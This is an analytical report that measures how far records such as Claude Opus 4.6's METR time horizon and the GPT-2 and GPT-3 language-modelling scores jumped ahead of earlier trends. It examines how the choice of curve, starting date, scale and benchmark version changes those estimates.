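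The Egyptian pyramids show why the second record in such a run is hard to judge. According to Grace, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. The next record, the Meidum Pyramid, was also a jump of more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace did not count this jump as robust, because it was fairly unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser.

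### How the shape changed the Great Eastern's result

The estimate that the Great Eastern was about 400 years early assumes that ship sizes grew linearly or exponentially. Grace noticed that the Royal Navy's largest ships, used in place of missing worldwide data, had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite on a particular date, in this case in the late 1860s. Compared with the hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only about 11 years early by one measure of size and 13 by another. The navy's series had eight jumps of more than ten years on one measure and eleven on the other, but none on either measure when compared with the hyperbola.

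A hyperbola also limits how early anything can be. If T is the date at which the curve becomes infinite and t₁ is the date of the last record, a new record m times as large is worth

gross years = (T − t₁) × (1 − 1/m)

A ship five times as large as the last record, as the Great Eastern roughly was by weight, counts as four fifths of the time left before T. An infinitely large ship would count as all of it, so the 11 or 13 years were close to the most any ship could have scored in 1858.

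Neither trend predicted what happened next. Although the hyperbola fitted the earlier records better, it implied that ships would become infinitely large in the 1860s. The other trend implied that it would take 400 years for someone to build a larger ship than the Great Eastern, but on many measures it took about forty.

### How the period changed the land speed record

Land speed records show how much the starting date can matter even when the curve's shape stays the same. On 13 October 1964, the American driver Craig Breedlove set a record of 468.7 miles per hour in a jet-powered car. Two days later he raised it to 526.3. The table shows how many years of earlier progress the second run equaled on three linear trends, calculated here from the record speeds.

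| Start of the trend | Speed at the start (mph) | Earlier rate (mph per year) | Net years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record, 1898 | 39.2 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Last record before jet cars, 1947 | 394.2 | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| Breedlove's first jet record, 1963 | 407.4 | 51 | 1.1 |

The run counts as a discontinuity only against the trend that starts in 1947. The trend from 1898 includes decades of fast early progress, and the trend from 1963 includes little except other jet cars. The result of AI Impacts' own study of land speed also depended on the choice of trend. The study found no jump of ten years on a single line through all the records, but four when it divided them into several straight trends.

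The starting date slightly changes what the comparison measures. A trend from 1947 shows how surprising the run was to someone used to piston engines. By October 1964, anyone following the sport knew about jet cars, so the trend from 1963 was more relevant to them, though it covered just 14 months.

### Scales for scores that stop at 100%

Most benchmark scores are percentages, and neither of AI Impacts' default shapes suits them over their whole range. A straight line eventually passes 100%, and an exponential curve passes it sooner. Three scales are in common use:

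- The raw score treats every percentage point as equal.
- The logarithm of the error rate treats every halving of the errors as equal, so going from 20% wrong to 10% counts as much as going from 2% to 1%.
- The logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. It is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

The logit is close to the logarithm of the score when the score is near zero, and to the negative logarithm of the error rate when the score is near 100%. It therefore suits a benchmark where models start near zero and end near a perfect score.

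Suppose the record rises from 60% to 80% in two years, and a year later a new model scores 92%.

| Scale | Earlier rate per year | Gain | Gross years | Net years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 10 points | 12 points | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.35 | 0.92 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Logit | 0.49 | 1.06 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The new model is either nearly on trend or more than a year and a half early. (For the error rate, the table gives the size of the fall.) The standard formula for an exponential trend uses the logarithm of the score itself, which would put the model almost exactly on trend. But that trend would predict a score of 107% a year later, which is a good reason to reject it.

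On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25%, so scores should be rescaled to make 25% the zero point before taking the logit. This lowers the logit result from 1.2 net years to 0.9. Near the top of the scale, a single question can shift the logit a lot. On a test of 198 questions, at the rate in the table, going from 196 correct answers to 197 counts as 1.4 years of progress, while going from 99 to 100 counts as about two weeks. A perfect score counts as infinitely far ahead. When scores are this high, the logit mostly magnifies chance and the raw score has almost no room to jump, so it is better to use a different benchmark.

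### Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's time horizon

Time horizons have no such upper limit in principle, and they have tended to grow exponentially, so a doubling is the natural unit of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set a record of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025. Eight weeks later, in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours 59 minutes. In minutes, the gain is

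log₂(719 / 394) = 0.87 doublings

The next step is to find how long a doubling usually took. In January, before it had a figure for either model, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time for three periods. The conversions into months are this report's own.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Gross months | Net months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 3.7 | 1.9 |
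| 2024 | 89 days | 2.5 | 0.7 |

People often round these rates to a doubling every seven months for the long trend and every 3.5 months for the recent one. With the round numbers, Opus 4.6 made about six months of progress at the long-trend rate, or about three months at the recent rate, in a little under two months.

METR gets its doubling times from a line of best fit. Averaging between the first and last points, as AI Impacts does, gives a similar doubling time. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, so the record doubled 6.6 times in the 33 months before GPT-5.2, or once every five months. At that rate, Opus 4.6 was 2.5 months early.

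AI Impacts' third-point rule supports using the faster rates, because 2024 and 2025 had far more than two fast records. The slower rate is still worth considering, because part of the measured speed depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR replaced and added tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

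The statistician Fithian (2026) raises a more basic problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the time horizon by ten. Models passed through the easier range mostly in 2024, so progress in that period looks faster than it was. In the extreme case where the doublings from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 30 minutes are excluded, the record would have doubled only every nine months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 would be nearly six months early instead of 2.5.

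The choice of shape matters even more than the choice of period. On a straight line through GPT-2's two seconds and GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours, the record rose by 58 minutes a year, and Opus 4.6 was about five and a half years early. METR's comparison of fits is a strong reason to reject that line. A curve steeper than an exponential is harder to rule out, and on such a curve Opus 4.6 would be less early than in the table, or even late. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tested four shapes on METR's results, including an exponential and two that accelerated, and found that all four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The exponential reaches a time horizon of 125 years in 2032 on average, and one of the accelerating curves reaches it in 2029.

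### How METR's modelling choices move the result

Both time horizons in the calculation are estimates. To produce one, METR has a model attempt about 230 tasks, fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this fitting that had raised recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter. Later that month, METR (2026) published a study of how much other choices affect the estimates.

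Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the limit of the test, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. A few unexpected failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When the study changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Other models' time horizons hardly changed. At 9 hours, Opus 4.6's lead on the slowest trend shrinks from 3.8 months to about one.

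The choice of tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could in theory train a model on them. Using only the private tasks changed most models' time horizons by no more than 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. If GPT-5.2's stays at 6 hours 34 minutes, Opus 4.6's gain over it is 0.13 doublings. That equals 25 days of progress even at the slowest of METR's three rates. Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2, so it would be about a month late.

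Almost all of that difference comes from four machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5's success rates on these tasks ranged from 0% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's from 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores seemed legitimate. The private-only result therefore probably understates Opus 4.6's improvement, but it shows that a few tasks can determine whether a release counts as early.

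METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On that metric, Opus 4.6 raised the record from 55 minutes to 70, a gain of 0.35 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, the model arrived less than half a month early.

The sampling error is larger than any of these differences. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The low end is below GPT-5.2's record, and the high end would make Opus 4.6 more than a year and a half early at the slowest rate. But the interval overstates the uncertainty about the jump between the two models, because it allows for a completely different set of tasks and both models were tested on the same ones.

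An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The errors that matter are those that affect the newest model more than its predecessors, as the choice of public or private tasks did.

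### Level jumps and slope changes

Net years measure a level jump, a one-off step above the trend line. A slope change, which is a lasting change in the yearly rate, can add up to far more progress without any release standing out.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, describes a case in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven. After the two years, they are about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend, a gain that would take two more years at the old rate. Suppose twelve releases produced this progress, one every two months. Each would add four months of progress at the old rate, extending the record's lead over the old trend by only two months. The lead would reach two years without any single release looking remarkable.

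We can tell which kind of change has happened only from later releases. After a pure level jump, they stay about the same number of years ahead of the old trend. If the slope has increased, their lead keeps growing. If the lead shrinks, as it did in chess after 2008, the jump only brought forward progress that would have happened anyway under the old trend.

A change in slope also changes how much progress a year represents. The time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of nearly 11 if it doubles every 3.5 months. The same gain is therefore worth half as many years at the faster rate. Two releases that were each "a year early" may represent very different gains if one judgement uses the rate before 2024 and the other uses the rate since.

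Fast growth makes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold very hard to meet. With a seven-month doubling time, a model would have needed a time horizon of about 108 years, counting 24 hours a day, to make ten gross years of progress over GPT-5.2. With a 3.5-month doubling time, it would have needed a time horizon of about 16 million years.

METR could not have measured either. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. GPT-5.2's record is 1.3 doublings below 16 hours, or about eight gross months at the slowest of METR's three rates. The lack of a ten-year jump on this metric is therefore not evidence that none occurred. The problem remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title says these capabilities "are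 getting harder to measure".

### Reporting every defensible fit

Because these choices can change the answer so much, a single figure is rarely enough. Epoch AI, for example, compared eight curves when it looked for a speed-up in AI progress. For a single release, the following routine is usually sufficient:

1. Hide the new score and plot only the earlier records. Keep each shape that describes them reasonably well, and always include AI Impacts' default.
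2. Use the whole record series as one period. Add a later starting date if at least two fast records in a row came before the release.
3. For percentage scores, repeat the calculation on the raw, logarithmic and logit scales, after correcting for guessing.
4. If the score is itself an estimate, as a time horizon is, repeat the calculation with the main alternative estimates for both the old and the new model.
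5. Report the lowest and highest net years, and say which choices produced them. If you leave out a fit, give the reason, for example that it predicts scores above 100%.

The range is often enough to answer one question but not another. For Opus 4.6, every fit gives less than ten years, but only some fits show the model ahead of its trend.

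## GPT-2 and its zero-shot language modelling scores

In February 2019, OpenAI tested GPT-2 on eight language modelling datasets without training it on any of them, and it beat the best published result on seven. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) published the scores in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model.

| Dataset | Text | Measure | Previous record | GPT-2 |
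|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Passages from novels | Perplexity | 99.8 | 8.63 |
| LAMBADA | The same | Accuracy | 59.23% | 63.24% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Children's books | Accuracy | 85.7% | 93.30% |
| Children's Book Test, named entities | Children's books | Accuracy | 82.3% | 89.05% |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | Perplexity | 39.14 | 18.34 |
| Penn Treebank | Newspaper articles | Perplexity | 46.54 | 35.76 |
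| enwik8 | Wikipedia | Bits per character | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| text8 | Wikipedia | Bits per character | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | Perplexity | 18.3 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | Shuffled sentences | Perplexity | 21.8 | 42.16 |

Lower scores are better on every measure except accuracy. Bits per character is a loss that uses base-2 logarithms and averages over characters instead of words.

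Radford and colleagues did not convert these results into years. The figures in years below were calculated for this report from published scores and their months of publication, using the logarithm of perplexity unless stated otherwise.

### Penn Treebank

Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words from the Wall Street Journal, was for years the usual test for new language models. In September 2014, *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) reported a perplexity of 78.4. Exactly four years later, *FRAGE* (2018) reported 46.54, which was the record until GPT-2 beat it five months later.

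earlier rate = (ln 78.4 − ln 46.54) / 4 = 0.130 a year

gross years = (ln 46.54 − ln 35.76) / 0.130 = 2.0

net years = 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6

On raw perplexity, the result is 0.9 net years.

Both of the earlier scores are open to question. The 78.4 belongs to a single model, but Zaremba and colleagues also averaged the predictions of 38 models and got 68.7, which is a better starting point for a series that tracks the best scores. The 46.54 depends on dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps adjusting its parameters as it reads the test text. The same model scored 53.31 without it, and that score is more comparable because neither GPT-2 nor the 2014 models used dynamic evaluation.

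| Earlier scores | Yearly fall in perplexity | Net years |
|---|---|---|
| 78.4 (September 2014) to 46.54 (September 2018) | 12.2% | 1.6 |
| 68.7 (2014, average of 38 models) to 46.54 | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| 78.4 to 53.31, neither with dynamic evaluation | 9.2% | 3.7 |
| 47.69 (November 2017) to 46.54, both with dynamic evaluation | 2.9% | 8.6 |
| 54.44 (November 2017) to 53.31, neither with dynamic evaluation | 2.5% | 15.4 |

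The last row passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but its rate of earlier progress is based on one small improvement over ten months. Before that, the best score had fallen from 66.0 in 2016 to 47.69 in November 2017, a larger step than GPT-2's on a logarithmic scale. A trend that starts just after that step leaves out most of the recent progress, so the first three rows are better estimates.

### Two WikiText records for one test text

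The result on WikiText-2 looks similar at first. The best perplexity was 80.8 in September 2016, when *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) introduced the dataset, and 39.14 two years later. At that rate, GPT-2's perplexity of 18.34 was 1.7 net years early.

On WikiText-103, GPT-2 was only roughly two weeks early. The record fell from 40.8 in December 2016 to 18.3 in January 2019, or about 32% a year. Transformer-XL held the January record, and *GNN-LM* (2021) also lists its score as 18.3. GPT-2 scored 17.48 a month later, an improvement worth about six weeks of progress at that rate.

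These two results are for the same test articles. According to *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018), the datasets differ in their training text, which has about 2 million words in WikiText-2 and 103 million in WikiText-103. Their vocabularies also differ, so they replace different rare words with a placeholder, but Grave, Joulin and Usunier considered scores on the two comparable in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016). They found that an ordinary model trained on the larger set scored 48.7, while their best model trained on the smaller set scored 68.9.

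GPT-2's 1.7 years of progress on WikiText-2 therefore mostly reflect the small amount of text its rivals were trained on. Transformer-XL, which was trained on more text, had already predicted the same articles about as well.

*Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (2018) improved the WikiText-103 record more than GPT-2 did, using a model trained on the dataset. It lowered the record perplexity from 29.2 to between 18.7 and 20.5, depending on how much text the model could read at once. That was about one net year ahead of the trend since December 2016. Giving one version of the model more of the preceding text during the test lowered its perplexity from 20.51 to 19.03, a larger difference than GPT-2's lead over Transformer-XL.

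### LAMBADA, where perplexity and accuracy disagree

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a short passage from a novel. According to *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), its makers first discarded any passage in which one of four language models gave the correct word a probability of 0.00175 or more. They then kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and nobody guessed it from the last sentence alone.

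GPT-2's perplexity on this test was less than a tenth of the record OpenAI cited, but its accuracy was only four points above the accuracy record.

The cited perplexity record is doubtful. Radford and colleagues attribute the 99.8 to Grave and colleagues, whose paper gives a perplexity of 138 on LAMBADA's development passages. A neighbouring table in that paper lists 99.9 for text8, so OpenAI may have taken the number from the wrong dataset. By July 2018, *Universal Transformers* (2018) had reported perplexities of 134 on the development passages and 142 on the test passages. GPT-2's improvement was therefore probably larger than OpenAI reported.

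*Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension* (Hoang, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) set the accuracy record of 59.23% in October 2018. It lists 51.6% as the best result from 2017. The table uses raw percentage points for accuracy.

| Measure | Earlier scores | GPT-2 | Net years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole series | 768 (June 2016) to 134 (July 2018) | 8.63 | 2.7 |
| Perplexity, recent series | 138 (December 2016) to 134 (July 2018) | 8.63 | 147 |
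| Perplexity, with OpenAI's cited record | 768 (June 2016) to 99.8 (December 2016) | 8.63 | −1.6 |
| Accuracy, any system | 51.6% (March 2017) to 59.23% (October 2018) | 63.24% | 0.5 |
| Accuracy, ordinary next-word prediction | 0.1% (June 2016) to 19% (July 2018) | 52.66% | 3.1 |

Perplexity alone can put GPT-2 anywhere from a year and a half late to nearly 150 years early, depending on how the trend is drawn. The series has only three points, and almost all of the fall in perplexity happened between the first two. GPT-2 looks late if the trend includes that fall, because the trend is then very fast, and early if the trend leaves it out and is almost flat.

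The first score is a poor guide to normal progress. LAMBADA's selection process guaranteed that the four models used for filtering would have a perplexity above 571 on it, and similar models were bound to do badly too. The dataset's makers called their own tests very preliminary. Much of the early improvement came from giving a model a memory of recent words, which helps a lot because the missing word appears earlier in more than 80% of the passages.

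Accuracy changes less than perplexity because it counts only whether the model's first choice is correct. A perplexity of 134 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.7% for the correct word, and a perplexity of 8.63 corresponds to 11.6%. A model can improve that much on many passages and still rank a different word first. The smallest version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.13, about a quarter of the earlier record, but its accuracy of 45.99% was 13 points below the accuracy record.

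The accuracy record also depends on a change that OpenAI made after looking at GPT-2's mistakes. The model often predicted a word that could continue the sentence but not end it, so OpenAI added a filter that excluded stop words, which are very common words such as "the". The filter raised accuracy from 52.66%, which was below the previous record of 59.23%, to 63.24%.

The earlier record holder had a different kind of help, because it could choose only words that appeared in the passage. This made the task easier but guaranteed a wrong answer on about 19% of the questions. The last row of the table compares models that had neither kind of help and only predicted the next word. This comparison gives 3.1 net years on the raw score but none on the logit scale, where the rise from 0.1% to 19% counts as a very large amount of earlier progress.

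The LAMBADA paper treats accuracy as the measure of interest because people can name the missing word exactly. It adds perplexity because nearly every model's accuracy was close to zero, so accuracy could not distinguish between them. People's ability to name the word is a good reason to prefer accuracy for judging success on the task, but accuracy has less room for a jump than perplexity. At the 2017–2018 rate of progress, even a perfect score would have been only about eight net years early.

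Nine months after GPT-2 set the accuracy record on LAMBADA, Cheng and Erk (2019) beat it in *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* with a model that had a tiny fraction of GPT-2's parameters. They trained their model specifically for LAMBADA and taught it which words in a passage refer to the same person or thing.

### One Billion Word and the remaining datasets

On the One Billion Word benchmark, GPT-2's perplexity of 42.16 was nearly twice the record. The best single-model perplexity had fallen from 30.0 in February 2016 to 21.8 in January 2019, about 10% a year. At that rate, GPT-2 was about six years behind the trend.

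Radford and colleagues suggest two reasons for GPT-2's weak result on One Billion Word. It is the largest of the datasets, so models trained on it have plenty of text to learn its style from. Its makers also shuffled the sentences, so the preceding text doesn't help predict the next sentence. GPT-2 can read up to 1,024 tokens at once, which helps with novels and encyclopedia articles but is almost useless here.

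In the Children's Book Test, a model chooses a missing word from ten options. GPT-2 beat the previous record on named entities by 6.75 points, but that record had stood since October 2016. The gain would count as a ten-year jump only if scores had been rising by less than about 0.55 points a year. In 2016 alone, they rose from 79.6%, the best earlier result that Hoang and colleagues list, to 82.3%, so GPT-2 was probably close to the trend.

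GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had gains of 0.06 bits per character on enwik8 and 0.10 on text8. For comparison, Transformer-XL's enwik8 score improved by 0.04 bits per character when its developers enlarged the model from 88 million to 277 million parameters.

### Whether the comparison is fair to GPT-2 and its rivals

Zero-shot testing put GPT-2 at a disadvantage because the datasets contain unusual text. Penn Treebank's standard version has no capital letters or punctuation, and it replaces every number with the letter N. It also allows only 10,000 different words and replaces the rest, nearly 5% of the text, with a placeholder. A model trained on Penn Treebank learns these conventions, but the placeholder appeared only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of web text used to train GPT-2.

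This problem also affects other models. *Any-Precision LLM* (2024) describes splitting the placeholder into five ordinary characters because treating it as a special unknown word would greatly increase a model's perplexity.

OpenAI reduced the disadvantage by using reversible rules to make the text look more normal, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. If the whole benefit applied to Penn Treebank, GPT-2 would have scored between about 38 and 41 without the rules, and its 1.6 net years would shrink to between 0.6 and 1.1. Radford and colleagues call the rules a simple form of adaptation to the dataset, so the "zero-shot" scores still involved some adjustment for the tests.

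GPT-2's great advantage was the amount of text it was trained on. Its 40 gigabytes of text contain roughly 7 billion words, assuming six bytes per word, while Penn Treebank provides 929,000 words for training. Researchers had mostly competed to learn as much as possible from that small collection, so the earlier rate of progress reflects a limit on training data that did not apply to GPT-2. The effect is clearest on WikiText, where GPT-2's lead almost disappears once the other models are trained on 103 million words.

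The result also depended on building a model large enough to use the extra text. OpenAI trained four sizes of model on the same web pages, and only the two largest beat the record on Penn Treebank. The smallest had a perplexity of 65.85, far worse than the record, and the next size came close with 47.33.

GPT-2 belongs in a series of the best scores by any system, but not in one limited to models trained only on Penn Treebank. A series of zero-shot scores would be the fairest comparison in principle, but we can't calculate the earlier rate of zero-shot progress from records set by models trained on the benchmark. The 1.6 years therefore don't measure how quickly zero-shot ability was improving.

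Another possible advantage is that GPT-2's training data contained some of the test text. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from the training data and measured how many eight-word sequences in each test set also appeared in the remaining web pages. They made the same comparison with each dataset's own training text.

| Test set | Overlap with GPT-2's training text | Overlap with the dataset's own training text |
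|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| enwik8 | 6.31% | 7.50% |
| text8 | 3.94% | 2.34% |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% |
| One Billion Word | 3.75% | 13.19% |

On average, the overlap was 3.2% for GPT-2 and 5.9% for models that used the datasets' own training text. Memorised passages could therefore also have helped the earlier record holders, which had more overlap than GPT-2 on most of these datasets.

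Excluding every LAMBADA passage that has any overlap with the training data changes GPT-2's perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and its accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. Neither change makes a noticeable difference to the figures in years. The method can miss paraphrased passages, but copied text is clearly not the main reason for GPT-2's LAMBADA scores.

### Which choices reach ten years

With the longer trends, none of these results reaches ten net years. The figures are between 0.9 and 3.7 for Penn Treebank, 1.7 for WikiText-2, almost zero for WikiText-103, 2.7 for LAMBADA perplexity, and 0.5 for LAMBADA accuracy.

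Starting the trend late can produce a discontinuity on three datasets. On Penn Treebank, it is 15.4 net years without dynamic evaluation, as shown above. It is 16 net years on WikiText-2 if the trend starts with the score of 40.68 from November 2017, and 147 net years on LAMBADA perplexity if the trend starts in December 2016. In all three cases, the earlier rate comes from only two scores that are close together. The WikiText-2 discontinuity disappears if the comparison includes models trained on more text.

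GPT-2's LAMBADA perplexity is harder to dismiss, because the longer trend is unreliable too. That trend starts with models that the dataset's makers had almost guaranteed would fail, and it is so steep that even a perfect perplexity of 1 would have been only 5.3 net years early. Rates from other datasets give a rough check. If LAMBADA perplexity would normally have fallen by 32% a year, as on WikiText-103, GPT-2 was 6.5 net years early. At 12% a year, as on Penn Treebank, it was about 20 years early. It would reach the ten-year threshold at about 23% a year.

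GPT-2 may therefore have caused a moderate discontinuity in LAMBADA perplexity, but it would not be a robust one by AI Impacts' standard, because three scattered scores do not establish a trend.

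## GPT-3 and the dispute over the Penn Treebank trend

OpenAI could repeat few of GPT-2's language modelling tests on GPT-3. Four of them used Wikipedia text, which was in GPT-3's training data, as was much of the One Billion Word benchmark. Penn Treebank was still usable because its articles are older than the modern web. In May 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had a zero-shot perplexity of 20.5 on it, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2.

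In late 2021, that score started a long argument in the comments on Yudkowsky (2021), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The post is a transcript of a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects the decisive advance in AI to be sudden, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks gradual progress is more likely. Christiano commented that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's view.

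### Barnett's graph

Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, backed Christiano with a graph of Penn Treebank records. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity but "not a very shocking one", because ordinary progress would have reached the same score in one or two more years. He used the word "discontinuity" more loosely than AI Impacts, whose threshold is ten years of earlier progress.

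The scores and dates in OpenCodePapers' *Language modelling on Penn Treebank word*, a copy of an old leaderboard, are enough to check his estimate. On a logarithmic scale, with the trend starting in September 2014:

earlier rate = (ln 78.4 − ln 35.76) / 4.44 = 0.177 a year

gross years = (ln 35.76 − ln 20.5) / 0.177 = 3.14

net years = 3.14 − 1.28 = 1.86

The table repeats the calculation with other choices. In the last two rows, the earlier rate covers progress only up to the last record before GPT-2, but the gain is still GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2.

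| Period for the earlier rate | Scale | Gross years | Net years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to GPT-2 | Raw perplexity | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 2014 to GPT-2 | Logarithm | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 2014 to September 2018 | Raw perplexity | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 2014 to September 2018 | Logarithm | 4.3 | 3.0 |

Barnett's figure of "one or two years" therefore fits the logarithmic scale when GPT-2 is included. The raw scale is hard to defend here because, at 9.6 points a year, the record would have reached a perfect perplexity of 1 by the autumn of 2022.

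Whether to include GPT-2 in the trend depends on the question. AI Impacts includes it by default because it held the previous record. But GPT-2 was 1.6 years early, so including it makes the trend steeper and GPT-3 less surprising. Together, the two models put the record 4.6 years ahead of the trend from 2014 to 2018.

No model could realistically have made a ten-year jump on this test in 2020. At the rate that includes GPT-2, it would have needed a perplexity below 4.9, and perplexity can only fall so far because text is never fully predictable. *Forecasting progress in language models*, a post that extrapolates records of this kind, cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character for English, which is a perplexity of about 10 at the post's average of 5.6 characters per word. A model that reached that perplexity in May 2020 would have been 5.8 net years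 early, or 8.3 at the rate that excludes GPT-2. The limit is approximate because Shannon's estimate is for ordinary English, not Penn Treebank's simplified text.

### A possible record between the two models

The leaderboard lists one score between GPT-2's and GPT-3's. In April 2019, *Language Models with Transformers* (Wang, Li and Smola, 2019) reported a perplexity of 31.34 for a modified version of Google's BERT trained further on Penn Treebank. If that was the previous record, GPT-3's jump shrinks to 1.0 net year on the logarithmic scale and to zero on the raw scale.

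However, Wang and colleagues' figure is per word piece, while the older records are per word. They also tested an older type of model with BERT's word pieces and got 38.04, compared with 54.44 on the leaderboard for that type of model with whole words. Switching to word pieces would have been enough on its own to beat the record of 46.54 that stood before GPT-2.

These two scores allow a rough conversion. If the older model predicts the text equally well whether it is scored per word or per piece, its loss per word is 1.10 times its loss per piece. Multiplying the April 2019 model's loss by the same factor gives a perplexity of about 44 per word, much worse than GPT-2's. The April 2019 model therefore probably wasn't a record, and the 1.9-year figure doesn't need to change. OpenAI compared GPT-3's score directly with GPT-2's, and *Forecasting progress in language models* also treats GPT-3's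 score as per-word perplexity.

The leaderboard also dates a score of 46.34 to August 2017, which would make that score the record until GPT-2. But the model's name includes a technique whose own entry dates from November 2017, so the score probably comes from a later revision of the paper.

### Gwern's objection

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. He did not dispute the size of the jump, but asked why anyone would have cared about even a two-year advance in the record before seeing what the model could do.

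Gwern's main argument was that perplexity does not show which abilities appear at which level. He wrote that a model scoring 0.80 bits per character is useful, one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy, but that nothing about the scores makes this obvious. His numbers roughly match the real models. At 5.6 characters per word, GPT-3 scores 0.78, GPT-2 0.92 and the record before GPT-2 0.99. At the rate of progress from 2014 to GPT-2, going from 0.90 to 0.80, or from largely useless to useful by his account, would take a little over two years.

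Gwern imagined questioning a forecaster who has only the trend line. The forecaster can extend it but cannot say when a model will be able to hack computers, how large it must be to learn from a few examples in its prompt, or how much money the next small improvement will earn. In his view, the only perplexity level with a known meaning is the one that matches human ability, and a warning at that point comes too late.

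Gwern also argued that the line is smooth because overall perplexity averages hundreds or thousands of separate improvements, each with its own slow start, fast rise and plateau. Scores on individual tasks jump around, and particular abilities can change suddenly while the average stays smooth. He thought a trend line was more informative in Go, where a program's rating measures what its developers want it to do, which is win.

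The objection is to treating the 1.9-year figure, which measures perplexity, as a measure of ability. It doesn't show that the figure itself is wrong, and it applies to any metric whose connection to useful abilities is unknown. GPT-3's early reception gives the objection some support. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled that many people first dismissed the model as a huge expense for moderate gains in benchmark scores. Examples of its writing changed their minds over the following months.

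### What a continuing trend can hide

Another of Gwern's charges does concern the method. He complained that AI Impacts and others treat deep learning as unimportant because ImageNet scores follow a trend line, and called this "sheer numerology". He argued that progress continues only if a new approach takes over when the old one stops improving. Before AlphaGo, the Go program that beat human champions, programs based on an older search method were no longer improving much. Someone could draw a trend line from them to AlphaGo, but the older method would not have reached AlphaGo's level by itself.

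ImageNet in 2012 fits this description. The runner-up to AlexNet mislabelled 26.2% of the images, slightly more than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet there would have been no progress that year. But AI Impacts' estimate of three to six years measures only how early AlexNet came. A small jump by this measure doesn't imply that an invention was unimportant.

Penn Treebank shows the same pattern. After September 2018, models trained only on the dataset's own text nearly stopped improving. The best such model on the leaderboard scored 44.9 in September 2019, about 4% lower than the record a year earlier. Between 2014 and 2018, the record had fallen by 12% a year. At the slower pace, such models would have reached GPT-3's score in about 2040, though that date rests on a single year's improvement. GPT-3 was about two years ahead of the trend in records, but the approach that had set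 most of those records might have needed another twenty years to match it.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Barnett withdrew his remark that GPT-3 had attracted attention through good marketing. He explained that he was claiming only that GPT-3's results were predictable, since competent observers in 2018 who extrapolated charts would have expected similar results after about two more years of ordinary progress.

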